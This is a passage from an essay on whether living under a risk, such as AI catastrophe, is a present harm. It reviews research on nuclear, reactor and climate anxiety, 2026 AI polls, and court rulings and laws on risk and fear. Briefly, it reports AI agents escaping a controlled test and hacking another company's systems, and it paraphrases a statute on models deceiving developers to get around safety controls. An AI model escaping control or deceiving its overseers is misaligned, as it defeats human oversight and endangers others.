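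Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42 percent reached that score four to five years later, compared with 32 percent of those who had feared it less often and 24 percent of those who had not feared it at all. After adjustment for general anxiety and immature ways of coping, the odds for the most fearful group were about twice those for people who had not feared nuclear war (odds ratio 2.01, 95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.21). The article calls this a two-fold risk, which overstates it a little, because 42 percent is only about 1.7 times 24 percent.

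The fear came before the disorder, so it could have been the cause, but there are other explanations. A general tendency to be anxious predicted later disorder more strongly than nuclear fear did, with odds about 4.5 times higher in the most anxious group. The researchers adjusted for this tendency, but a short questionnaire measures it imperfectly, and they didn't ask about other specific fears. Teenagers who feared nuclear war every week may have feared exams, illness and burglars just as often. Some may already have been unwell in 1990 without having sought help. Poikolainen and colleagues acknowledge that the fear may only have been a sign of vulnerability. Even on the eve of a war, more than three-quarters of the sample had feared nuclear war less than once a week, which fits Walzer's picture of most people's lives.

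In *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) analysed a survey of 3,091 adults taken about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. On standard questionnaires, 23 percent had probable depression and 16 percent probable anxiety. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be depressed (an odds ratio of 1.22), but the association was almost the same for fear of conventional war (1.25), so the scale of the imagined disaster seems to have made little difference. Since the survey took place only once, depression may have caused the fear.

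Studies of nuclear anxiety less often look at behaviour, but *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* asked Czech university students what they had done as well as how they felt. Nearly half were concerned about a nuclear accident resulting from the war, and nearly a quarter had started to prepare for one, for instance by looking up the nearest bomb shelter or stockpiling food. Students who were more afraid of nuclear war also had higher depression and anxiety scores. Preparing takes time and money, so it is a present burden even for someone who stays calm, although looking up a shelter takes very little of either.

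### Living near a damaged reactor

Three Mile Island comes closer to Ava's situation, because people there knew about a danger that did them no reported physical harm. In March 1979, one of the two reactors at the nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. About 144,000 people left their homes for roughly a week. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* (Oe, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 35 studies that followed people after the three accidents. It reports no direct health problems from radiation at Three Mile Island and concludes that the main effect was on the mental health of workers and residents.

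The earliest study in the review found that demoralisation fell between the first and second months, but later results were inconsistent. At a comparison site in western Pennsylvania, which had reactors but no accident, women's distress rose over the following years because their husbands had lost their jobs. Without such a comparison group, researchers might have attributed distress of this kind to the reactor.

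In 1985 the operator restarted the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, after a dispute that had reached the courts. Researchers had a rare chance to measure the same people before and after a danger returned. *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart* found that symptoms rose after the restart among local mothers of young children, and that a sizable group reported fairly serious distress. The best predictors were depression or anxiety after the accident, symptoms already present before the restart, and a belief before the restart that they were personally at risk. Another study in the review by Oe and colleagues compared residents' bodily complaints one month before and two months after the restart, and found no increase.

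The two results are compatible if a restart mainly hurts people who are already vulnerable. Mothers of young children may also have more to fear than the average resident. In either case, a small average effect across the whole population could hide serious suffering in a few people.

Over the longer term, many residents seem to have got used to the plant. Prince-Embury and Rooney (1995), in *Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island*, found that residents' symptoms declined between 1985 and 1989, but that they became more afraid of developing cancer, felt less in control and had less faith in experts. In Herington's terms, their affective security improved while their belief-relative security got worse. Prince-Embury and Rooney suggest that residents adapted by coming to think of themselves as prepared for an emergency. But the sample consisted of people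 who had stayed in the area, and the most distressed may have moved away.

Fear of radiation also didn't set workers at Three Mile Island apart. *Correlates of mental health in nuclear and coal-fired power plant workers* (1983) compared 104 of them with 122 workers at another nuclear plant and 151 at two coal-fired plants. The coal workers had somewhat more symptoms than the nuclear workers. Negative feelings about work and marital strain were both associated with distress. People terrified of reactors would be unlikely to work at one, so we can infer little from this about the plant's neighbours.

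After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, concluded that the effect on mental health was the largest public health problem the accident had caused. But studies of this effect don't separate fear from other causes. The authorities relocated some 300,000 people and at first tried to hide the accident, and the Soviet Union collapsed five years later. There were also no credible figures on mental health from before the accident, as Oe and colleagues note. In the longer studies, depression eased with time, but people with greater exposure still had more anxiety, post-traumatic stress and bodily symptoms. An Estonian study that used medical registers found no significant change in stress reactions, depression or sleep disorders.

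Across all three accidents, 24 of the studies measured the same symptoms repeatedly. Ten found no change, eight found improvement, two found that people got worse, and four had mixed results. "No change" could mean that people stayed well or stayed ill. Four studies, covering Three Mile Island and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, sorted participants by how their symptoms changed over time, and each put more than half in groups with few symptoms.

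### Climate change

Climate change resembles AI more than a reactor does, because people can't move away from it. The best-known survey, by Hickman and colleagues in 2021, covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Brazil, Finland, India, Nigeria and the United States. According to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, an article on population and climate policy, 59 percent were very or extremely worried. More than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily life and functioning. VICE's *Fifty six percent of young people think humanity is doomed* reports that 75 percent found the future frightening.

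The 45 percent figure is unusual because it concerns impairment, but it seems too high to take literally. If nearly half of all young people in ten countries functioned badly because of climate change, teachers and doctors would presumably have noticed. Participants had to judge for themselves what was affecting their lives, and having just been asked about climate change may have made them more likely to blame it. Agreement that humanity is doomed is also hard to interpret, since the statement gives no date.

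Other work found more worry than distress. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 91 percent of participants said they were worried about the effects of climate change. Of the emotions they were asked about, "concerned" ranked highest and "depressed" lowest, just below "scared". Their average distress was in the middle of the scale and barely changed over a year (from 18.8 to 18.2), so there was little sign that they were getting used to the problem or being worn down by it. A counsellor interviewed for *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of mental health services, said that climate change didn't come up in sessions with young people. This is one person's experience, but it is surprising if the problem is as widespread as the larger survey suggests.

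Levels of worry also vary greatly between surveys. In *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*, a study from the Galápagos Islands, 70 percent of participants expressed fear or worry. The paper contrasts this with a 2009 survey of 350 young Swedes, in which 70 percent of the children and 38 percent of the adolescents worried little or not at all. Public discussion of the climate grew a great deal between the two surveys, which also asked different questions in very different places. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* points out that researchers also differ in what they mean by "climate anxiety", which some use for an emotion and others extend to its effects on daily life.

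Hickman and colleagues also found that distress was correlated with believing that governments were responding badly and with feeling betrayed. This fits Wolfendale's account of moral security, which holds that people can be worse off because those in power seem not to care what happens to them. If that account is right, some of the distress about a catastrophe is about how other people are behaving, and a credible response could relieve it before the danger fell much.

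### How many people fear an AI catastrophe

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning followed in September.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Politico polled 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought it almost certainly would, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. The Express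 Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is accurate, but only if the majority includes people who answered "moderate".

These polls measure worry or belief, and respondents probably do not hold these beliefs very firmly. If one in six American adults were really almost certain that AI would soon destroy humanity, many of them would probably have abandoned long-term plans. The results also depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes an earlier survey in which people had to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100 without a list to choose from. About 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Many people may therefore say they are concerned when a pollster raises the subject but rarely think about it otherwise.

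*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study in which most participants disagreed with extremely negative statements about AI. The article came out in March, so some of the contrast with the September polls could be due to the summer's news or to differences in wording. Participants who were less neurotic and less lonely took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale effects, as one would expect if anxious people are quicker to report this fear. Some Americans also expect the end of the world for reasons unrelated to AI. *American apocalypse* (DW, 2026) describes research in which a third of the people surveyed thought it would come in their lifetimes, though some meant extinction and others the collapse of civilisation.

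There is little evidence that the events of the summer increased people's fear. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported by The Straits Times, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36 percent in August. That change is within the usual sampling error for a poll of that size. Quinnipiac University found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Neither question was about extinction, though, so fear of a catastrophe may have risen without affecting the answers.

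Concern about AI was already high before these incidents. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June for *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that 52 percent of adults in a 2026 Pew survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But people can be more concerned than excited because of spam or cheating at school, so these percentages don't measure how many fear a catastrophe.

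### Telling it apart from fear for one's job

Losing a job to AI is a much more common fear, and it could happen without a catastrophe. Seventy-three percent of Americans under 30 told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects.

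The fear that AI will harm people and the fear that it will take jobs are hard to separate in practice. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and those who expected it to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Someone angry about losing her job may express this by telling a pollster that AI will destroy humanity. Or she may believe that AI threatens both jobs and humanity because she thinks it is very powerful.

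The standard psychological test of AI anxiety doesn't measure fear of human extinction. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* explains that the test, the AI Anxiety Scale, has 21 items on four subjects: learning to use AI, losing work to it, not understanding how it works, and malfunctions. A person could therefore be terrified of extinction and still get a low score. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports results from a version given to 3,270 German adults in January 2025. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, somewhat below the midpoint. Retired people were among those who scored highest, although they have no jobs to lose, which suggests that much of what the test measures is anxiety about unfamiliar technology.

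Reports from therapists also don't separate fear of catastrophe from other anxieties about AI. Boston 25 News' *Survey* cites a finding by Thriveworks, a therapy company, that about one in four Americans name AI as a source of anxiety. The company has an interest in a high number, and the question covered all kinds of anxiety about AI. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), two therapists say that more of their clients are anxious about AI, and one attributes much of this to the job market. According to Infobae, Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, told the Washington Post that most distress about AI concerns more immediate problems.

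Some people do seek help because of the larger danger. The clearest case is a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* (roughly, "AI depression" seeps into therapy clinics). She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She had also just learned that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her whatever else she was doing. This is distress, and it must have got in the way of other things. But she has obsessive-compulsive disorder and told the reporter that she tends to fall into spirals of anxiety. That doesn't make her suffering less real, though she might have suffered in much the same way over some other danger.

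The same article describes a workshop in Oregon where the therapist Rachel Wood asked a group of psychologists whether clients raised existential fears about AI, and about half said yes. A psychologist could say yes after hearing the fear from a single client, so the answers don't show how common it is among clients. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares the mood to depression over climate change. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, she describes people who feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting would be useless.

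### Savings, study and children

Changes of plan would be better evidence than answers to a pollster, because they cost something. Business Insider asked six specialists in AI safety whether their fears had affected their finances. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* summarise what they said:

| Specialist | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
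|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | More than 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has contributed nothing for about ten years |
| David Krueger | More than 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
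| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | No change |

Soares's estimate of a 50 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years and Yampolskiy's of 99.9 percent over a hundred both come to about 6.7 percent a year, if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, setting money aside for thirty years makes sense only if it will be worth about eight times as much to the saver then as it is now. Soares has stopped saving, while Yampolskiy continues because he would rather not be poor if humanity survives. Even a very high estimate of the danger doesn't determine what a person will do.

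A change in people's plans also doesn't show what caused it. Gleave saves more because he fears AI may make it hard for him to earn a living. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about saving for retirement because he thinks AI will make everyone rich. If fewer people saved for retirement, economists couldn't tell from the savings figures alone whether the cause was fear or hope.

Besides giving up a pension, Krueger has turned down well-paid jobs in the AI industry and chosen not to have children, according to Dagens PS. Omar gave up similar things, but six experts whom a magazine picked for their views can't show how common such sacrifices are. Even among AI researchers, such fears don't seem typical. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of written answers and found that most concerns were more immediate than extinction.

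There are also a few stories about students. *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* (Landymore) describes Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared she might not live to graduate. She gave up her degree but may have gained a purpose, since she now works for an AI safety organisation. The article also quotes a Harvard graduate who sympathises with students who leave, but his concern is their careers. He argues that if machines are about to automate your profession, each year of study shortens the time you have left to work in it.

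### What frightening headlines do to readers

Polls and interviews can't show whether warnings make people concerned or merely reach those who already were. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) therefore randomly assigned what participants read. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about current harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

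In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, as Kayser-Bril and others fear. There was no consistent sign that it does. Participants thought current harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of significance after correction, and the larger third experiment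 didn't repeat it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that governments and funders could still be distracted even if individual readers aren't.

Warnings can slightly change what people believe about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi report beliefs about AI's capability, likelihood and impact, which don't show whether people suffered a present loss, such as lost sleep. Each person took part only once, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasted. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with what an American could read in September 2026, when insiders were giving the warnings themselves.

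### How to measure the loss

A better study would have to measure how much AI risk worsens people's sleep, mood, work and plans. Nobody can vary the danger itself, since everyone is exposed to it, so researchers can only compare people who are more aware of it with people who are less aware. That comparison would miss anything Lena has lost, because she feels no fear and hasn't changed her plans.

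Researchers could follow a large group of people for several years and question them every few months. They would ask first about sleep, mood and daily life, and only then about AI, so that participants weren't prompted to blame it for their troubles. They would also ask about several fears: AI catastrophe, losing work to AI, war and climate change. After the next alarming incident, they could compare each person's answers with those she gave a few weeks earlier. Someone who is always anxious would be anxious both times, so her temperament wouldn't distort the comparison. If people slept worse as their fear of catastrophe rose, while their fear for their jobs stayed the same, the threat of catastrophe would be a more likely cause than the threat of losing work.

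A study of this harm would need a large sample, because serious impairment is probably rare. If 1 percent of American adults were badly affected, that would be more than two million people, but a poll of 2,000 would include only about twenty of them. Researchers could recruit extra people who say they are very concerned. The study would also need to run for years, since the experience of Three Mile Island residents suggests that distress can fade while belief in the danger grows. If most people adapt, a survey taken a week after frightening news would overstate the lasting harm.

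An experiment would give firmer evidence. It would be wrong to frighten people for months, but researchers could offer help to people who are already afraid. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a randomised trial of a short video intended to help adolescents with their feelings about climate change, is a precedent. In a trial for AI, half the participants, chosen at random, might receive counselling about their fear of an AI catastrophe, while the rest received equally good counselling that didn't mention AI. If the first group then slept better, worked better or went back to plans they had abandoned, the difference between the groups would be a minimum estimate of the harm the fear had been doing. The researchers would also have to record what participants did to reduce the danger, because anxiety about the climate often leads people to act,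 and treating the fear of AI might make participants stop.

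## What courts and legislators have counted as a loss

When people who feel endangered sue, a court has to decide on the existing evidence whether they have already lost something the law protects, and it has to give reasons. A judge may reject the claim on principle, holding that the claimants have lost nothing. Or she may accept that their loss could be real but reject the claim for administrative reasons, because she thinks courts couldn't tell honest claims from false ones or couldn't handle the number of people who would sue. When a claim fails for administrative reasons, we can't infer that the claimant was unharmed.

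### The restart at Three Mile Island

Before psychologists measured the effects of the 1985 restart at Three Mile Island, some residents had tried to make the government consider them. One of the plant's two reactors partly melted down in 1979, while the other was shut for refuelling. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the operator to keep the second reactor shut. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of residents, argued that restarting it would cause severe psychological damage. PANE said the accident had left people anxious and helpless, with skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and that they couldn't recover while a restart was possible. It also predicted that doctors, teachers and businesses would avoid the area.

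PANE relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The commission's licensing board advised it to consider the distress, but in December 1980 the four sitting commissioners split evenly, which kept the subject out of the hearings. One commissioner who opposed considering it wrote that Congress had chosen to have nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy".

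In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges sided with the residents. They reasoned that the act protects human health, which includes psychological health. The commission objected that distress is hard to quantify, but the judges replied that the act requires agencies to find ways of weighing values that nobody has yet quantified. They limited their ruling to medically recognised illness and excluded mere dissatisfaction with government policy. In his dissent, included in Cetient's copy of the case, Judge Wilkey complained that the commission would now have to assess how people perceive a risk instead of the risk itself.

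The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983). Writing for the court, Justice William Rehnquist noted that all the parties agreed psychological health could count. But he read the act as concerned with the physical environment, so it covers an effect only if that effect is closely enough connected to a physical change. He gave the example of government rules so strict that many hospitals closed and patients died. Those deaths would be terrible, he said, but nobody would call them environmental effects.

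The commission had studied the restart's direct physical effects, which were the release of low-level radiation, more local fog and a warmer Susquehanna River. It had also studied the chance of an accident and what an accident might do. PANE described a less direct harm, in which the restart would create a risk, residents would perceive the risk, and their perception would make them ill. Rehnquist wrote that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world", and he thought that including risk made the causal chain too long for the act. Justice William Brennan added that psychological injuries can fall under the act, for instance when they come from the direct sensory impact of a physical change.

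The ruling doesn't support Rowe's view that a pure risk harms nobody, though Rehnquist's remark about risk sounds like it. The ruling's test would leave out the deaths of hospital patients, so it clearly isn't a test of what harms people. Rehnquist also said that he didn't mean to belittle the residents' fears, and that whether a technology is worth its risks may be an important public question, which he left to the political process. In Bentham's terms, the commission had to study the danger but could ignore the alarm. Herington would find this odd, since he thinks only the alarm makes people worse off before an accident.

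The court also reasoned that agencies would need psychiatric experts, which might leave them too little money to protect the environment. Rehnquist doubted that agencies could distinguish people whom the risk had made ill from people who were upset because they disliked the decision. Researchers later measured the distress by comparing the same residents' symptoms before and after the restart, but separating fear of the reactor from anger at the government would have been harder.

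### Workers who breathed asbestos

Claims for damages raise the question more directly, because the court has to decide whether the claimant has suffered an injury. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railroad in New York, spent about an hour of each working day for three years removing asbestos insulation under Grand Central Terminal. He and his colleagues came out white with dust. The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley had no symptoms, but his expert witnesses put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 percent, and he said he had feared cancer since a safety class in 1987.

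In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that a railroad worker exposed to asbestos could not recover damages for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. Courts had long compensated people for the shock of immediate danger even without physical injury, including someone whom a train had narrowly missed. But Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the Court that contact with a substance that might cause disease many years later was not enough.

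Breyer's reasons for counting a moment of terror but not years of dread were mostly administrative. About 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. Juries would struggle to decide whether a strong reaction to a rise in the risk of death, such as from 23 to 28 percent, was reasonable and genuine. Money paid to frightened people might also leave less for those who later became ill. Breyer admitted that the court was raising these questions without knowing the answers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by one colleague, thought that being covered in asbestos dust was enough of a physical impact. She rejected this part of the claim only because Buckley had no objective evidence of severe distress. He had kept smoking, and had stayed in the job when he could have transferred.

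In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers et al* (2003), six former railroad workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos, sought compensation for their fear of cancer. An expert testified that about one in ten people with asbestosis had died of mesothelioma, an agonising cancer. The trial judge told the jury that it could compensate a reasonable fear of cancer, but not the increased risk of it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that instruction by five votes to four, with Ginsburg writing for the majority.

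The federal government had argued that the men could sue again if they developed cancer. Ginsburg answered that this would leave nothing for a man who spent years fearing cancer but never developed it. Her reasoning resembles Herington's view of Ava. The workers could not recover damages for the risk itself, but their fear was a loss they had already suffered, whether or not they later developed cancer.

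A worker must prove that his fear is "genuine and serious". Ginsburg called the evidence in this case notably thin, and one of the six workers did not testify to any concern about cancer. According to Courthouse News' *High Court Overturns $5M Award to Worker*, the court later threw out a Tennessee electrician's award because the jury had not been told about this requirement.

Buckley could have been just as frightened as a man with asbestosis. Ginsburg treated them differently partly because people with asbestosis have a higher risk of cancer and their symptoms constantly remind them of the danger. But she also observed that requiring a disease keeps the number of claimants manageable, because only a small fraction of exposed workers develop one. People living under the prospect of catastrophic AI harm have no such disease, so even someone whose fear met Ginsburg's standard of proof would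 be in Buckley's position.

### Harmless scars

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered an intermediate case in 2007. Several workers had pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the lining of the lungs. The plaques showed that the men had inhaled asbestos but caused no symptoms and didn't develop into anything worse. The workers argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and their anxiety together amounted to an injury. According to Stevens (2007), in *Johnston v NEI*, the court held that none of these was an injury for which the workers could sue, and that the three couldn't be added together to make one. *Risk and Anxiety* (2008) describes the decision, usually called *Rothwell*, as significant for its restrictive approach to damage in general.

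One of the men, Mr Grieves, had developed a psychiatric illness from worry. English law treats psychiatric illness as an injury, but Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim* explains that he lost because the judges held that the risk would not have made a person of reasonable fortitude ill. An AI company might find it harder to call such an illness unforeseeable if its own staff had told the public that AI could kill everyone.

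The Scottish Parliament disagreed with the judges. Its *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) (Scotland) Act 2009* declares that asbestos-related pleural plaques are "a personal injury which is not negligible". Insurers challenged the act and lost, according to Pinsent Masons' *Insurers lose Scottish pleural plaques appeal*. Two men with identical plaques could therefore have different rights in Edinburgh and London. The act shows that a legislature can create a claim without settling whether the claimant is worse off. It gave no claim to a worker who had inhaled asbestos but had no asbestos-related condition, however frightened he was.

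### The cost of check-ups

Buckley also asked for the cost of the extra medical tests he would need, which his side put at $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200 in total. Such a claim largely avoids the difficulty of proving what someone feels, because a doctor can say which tests a sensible patient would have. Ginsburg identified the injury as the financial burden of medical surveillance. On her account, the worker's loss is the money the risk gives him good reason to spend, so nobody needs to decide whether the risk is itself a harm.

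Several American courts had already accepted claims of this kind. One federal appeals court required claimants to show significant exposure to a hazardous substance through negligence, a significantly higher risk of serious disease, and a need for different tests from those a doctor would otherwise order. The tests had to make early detection possible and useful. But the majority in Buckley's case refused to recognise an unlimited right to a lump sum. Breyer pointed out that people actually injured by asbestos were settling their claims for about $12,500 on average. He left open more limited remedies, and noted that some state courts had suggested a supervised fund to pay for tests.

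Nobody can buy a private check-up for exposure to AI. The useful tests are of the AI systems themselves, and governments pay for some of them. That spending is a present cost of the danger, and Lena bears a little of it if she pays taxes, even though she has never worried about AI. Her share would be a real loss even if no catastrophe came, but it is tiny compared with what she has lost according to most theories of security.

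### The reckless driver behind you

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a risk that had left no physical trace, unlike the dust in the asbestos workers' lungs. The credit-reporting company TransUnion had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. Another 6,332 people in the lawsuit had the same alert on file, but no business had seen it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this larger group had suffered no concrete injury, which claimants need to sue in federal court.

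Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. He thought this was normally a reason to celebrate, not to sue. His example closely resembles Rowe's drunk driver. The reasoning here rests mostly on principle, although it concerns the constitutional role of federal courts rather than well-being in general.

Kavanaugh made two qualifications that matter for exposure to AI. A person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a court to prevent the harm, even if she can't claim damages for the risk after it has passed. This closely follows the distinction between *ex ante* and *ex post* judgement. He also left open whether distress from knowing about a risk could count as a concrete injury. The 6,332 people couldn't rely on this because they hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts.

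When the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, they alleged a harm that had already happened. Someone who sued an AI company over the risk of catastrophe alone would have no such event to point to. To get an injunction in federal court, she would have to show that the catastrophe was imminent enough, and experts disagree about that. To get damages, she would need an injury beyond the risk itself, and *Buckley* could make it hard to recover if that injury was fear.

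### Negligence without harm

In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) would drop the harm requirement from negligence, so that exposing someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk would be enough. (This is Ronen Perry, not the Perry who wrote about harm and counterfactuals.) Buckley could then have sued over the exposure itself. At present, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby harmed her. One federal appeals court put it as "No injury, no tort," and had said in an earlier case that speeding is wrongful but not a tort if nobody gets hurt.

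Adar and Perry think that careless conduct wrongs the person at risk whatever its consequences, and that the law should recognise this openly. Their argument doesn't rely on the Risk Harm Thesis. They note that courts and scholars usually try to fit risks into existing law, either by finding another harm that the risk caused, such as distress, or by treating the risk itself as a harm. The law already recognises some other wrongs regardless of their consequences. A homeowner can sue a trespasser who has done no damage, so Ripstein's stranger could not defend himself by showing that his nap did her no harm.

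They give three arguments. They consider it incoherent that lawyers call careless conduct a "breach of duty" when the person owed the duty has no remedy until the breach hurts her. They also think it unfair that she can only hope, while the person who endangered her isn't even reprimanded. And if negligence law is meant to prevent bad risks, they see no reason to wait until somebody is injured. Courts could order people to stop, make them give up their profits, or award damages in proportion to the risk.

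One judge asked whether a pedestrian has a claim against the driver of every car that might hit him. Adar and Perry can answer that only unreasonable risks would count, but many drivers take unreasonable risks, and a court would need a way to identify them. Fried's complaint applies here, since judges would probably end up comparing a risk's drawbacks with its benefits. Adar and Perry also consider the objections that people would lose too much freedom, that liability would discourage useful activities, and that the system would be expensive to run.

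Damages in proportion to risk would be unworkable for AI. If a company exposed eight billion people to a 1 percent chance of death, and a court valued each life at only a million dollars, the company would owe 80 trillion dollars. No company could pay that, so the rule would amount to a ban. Companies might also pay twice for the same harm, since it is unclear whether people who were compensated for the risk should still get full compensation if they are later injured.

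However, the argument about prevention is unusually strong for extinction, because nobody could sue afterwards. A judge who ordered a company not to release a system would have to decide the risk was unreasonable without an agreed estimate of its size, but waiting for an injury wouldn't help her.

### When a government fails to protect people

Under European human rights law, people can complain that their government has done too little about a danger, even if a private company or nature caused it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four of its members argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for private life includes effective protection by the state from serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being. It found that Switzerland had violated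 this right.

But the four women lost their individual claims. To count as a victim, a person had to be exposed to the effects of climate change with high intensity and have a pressing need for individual protection. The court set this threshold especially high because climate change affects everybody, and the human rights convention doesn't allow people to sue on behalf of the general public. The association could bring the case without showing that any member met the test. So the threshold limited who could sue individually, and the court didn't find that exposure below it was harmless.

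In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had failed to protect the claimants' right to life. They lived in a part of Campania, home to about 2.9 million people, where criminals had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The court found the risk "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable", and the claimants didn't have to prove that pollution had caused a particular illness. Scientific uncertainty about the effect on each person didn't excuse the government from acting.

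Of these decisions, this one comes closest to recognising a complaint for exposure alone. It doesn't establish that the residents were worse off just by being at risk, since a state can breach its duty to protect someone without setting back her interests. The pollution was also in the ground, the water and the air already, where officials could measure it. Someone making the same argument about AI would have to persuade the judges that a catastrophe was a genuine and ascertainable risk, with no record of earlier cases. If she lived outside Europe, like the Kenyan farmer, she would probably fail sooner. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the court rejected a climate case that young Portuguese applicants had brought against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

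### What the AI laws regulate

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Its preamble says that AI can cause psychological and societal harm as well as physical and economic harm, so a system that drives its users to despair could fall within the act's concerns. But the act does not treat people's insecurity about a future catastrophe as a harm in itself. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" have to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they don't have to find out how many people are afraid or compensate anyone for living with the danger.

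California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, also regulates the chance of disaster. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. This may give the public some of the assurance that Waldron describes, if the plans are good and developers follow them.

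The Californian act requires developers to report some events that injure nobody. A developer must notify the state if a model deceives it to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the act. The people the model endangered get no claim of their own, and they may learn of the incident only through an anonymised annual report.

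## Whether a decision to deploy should count the present loss

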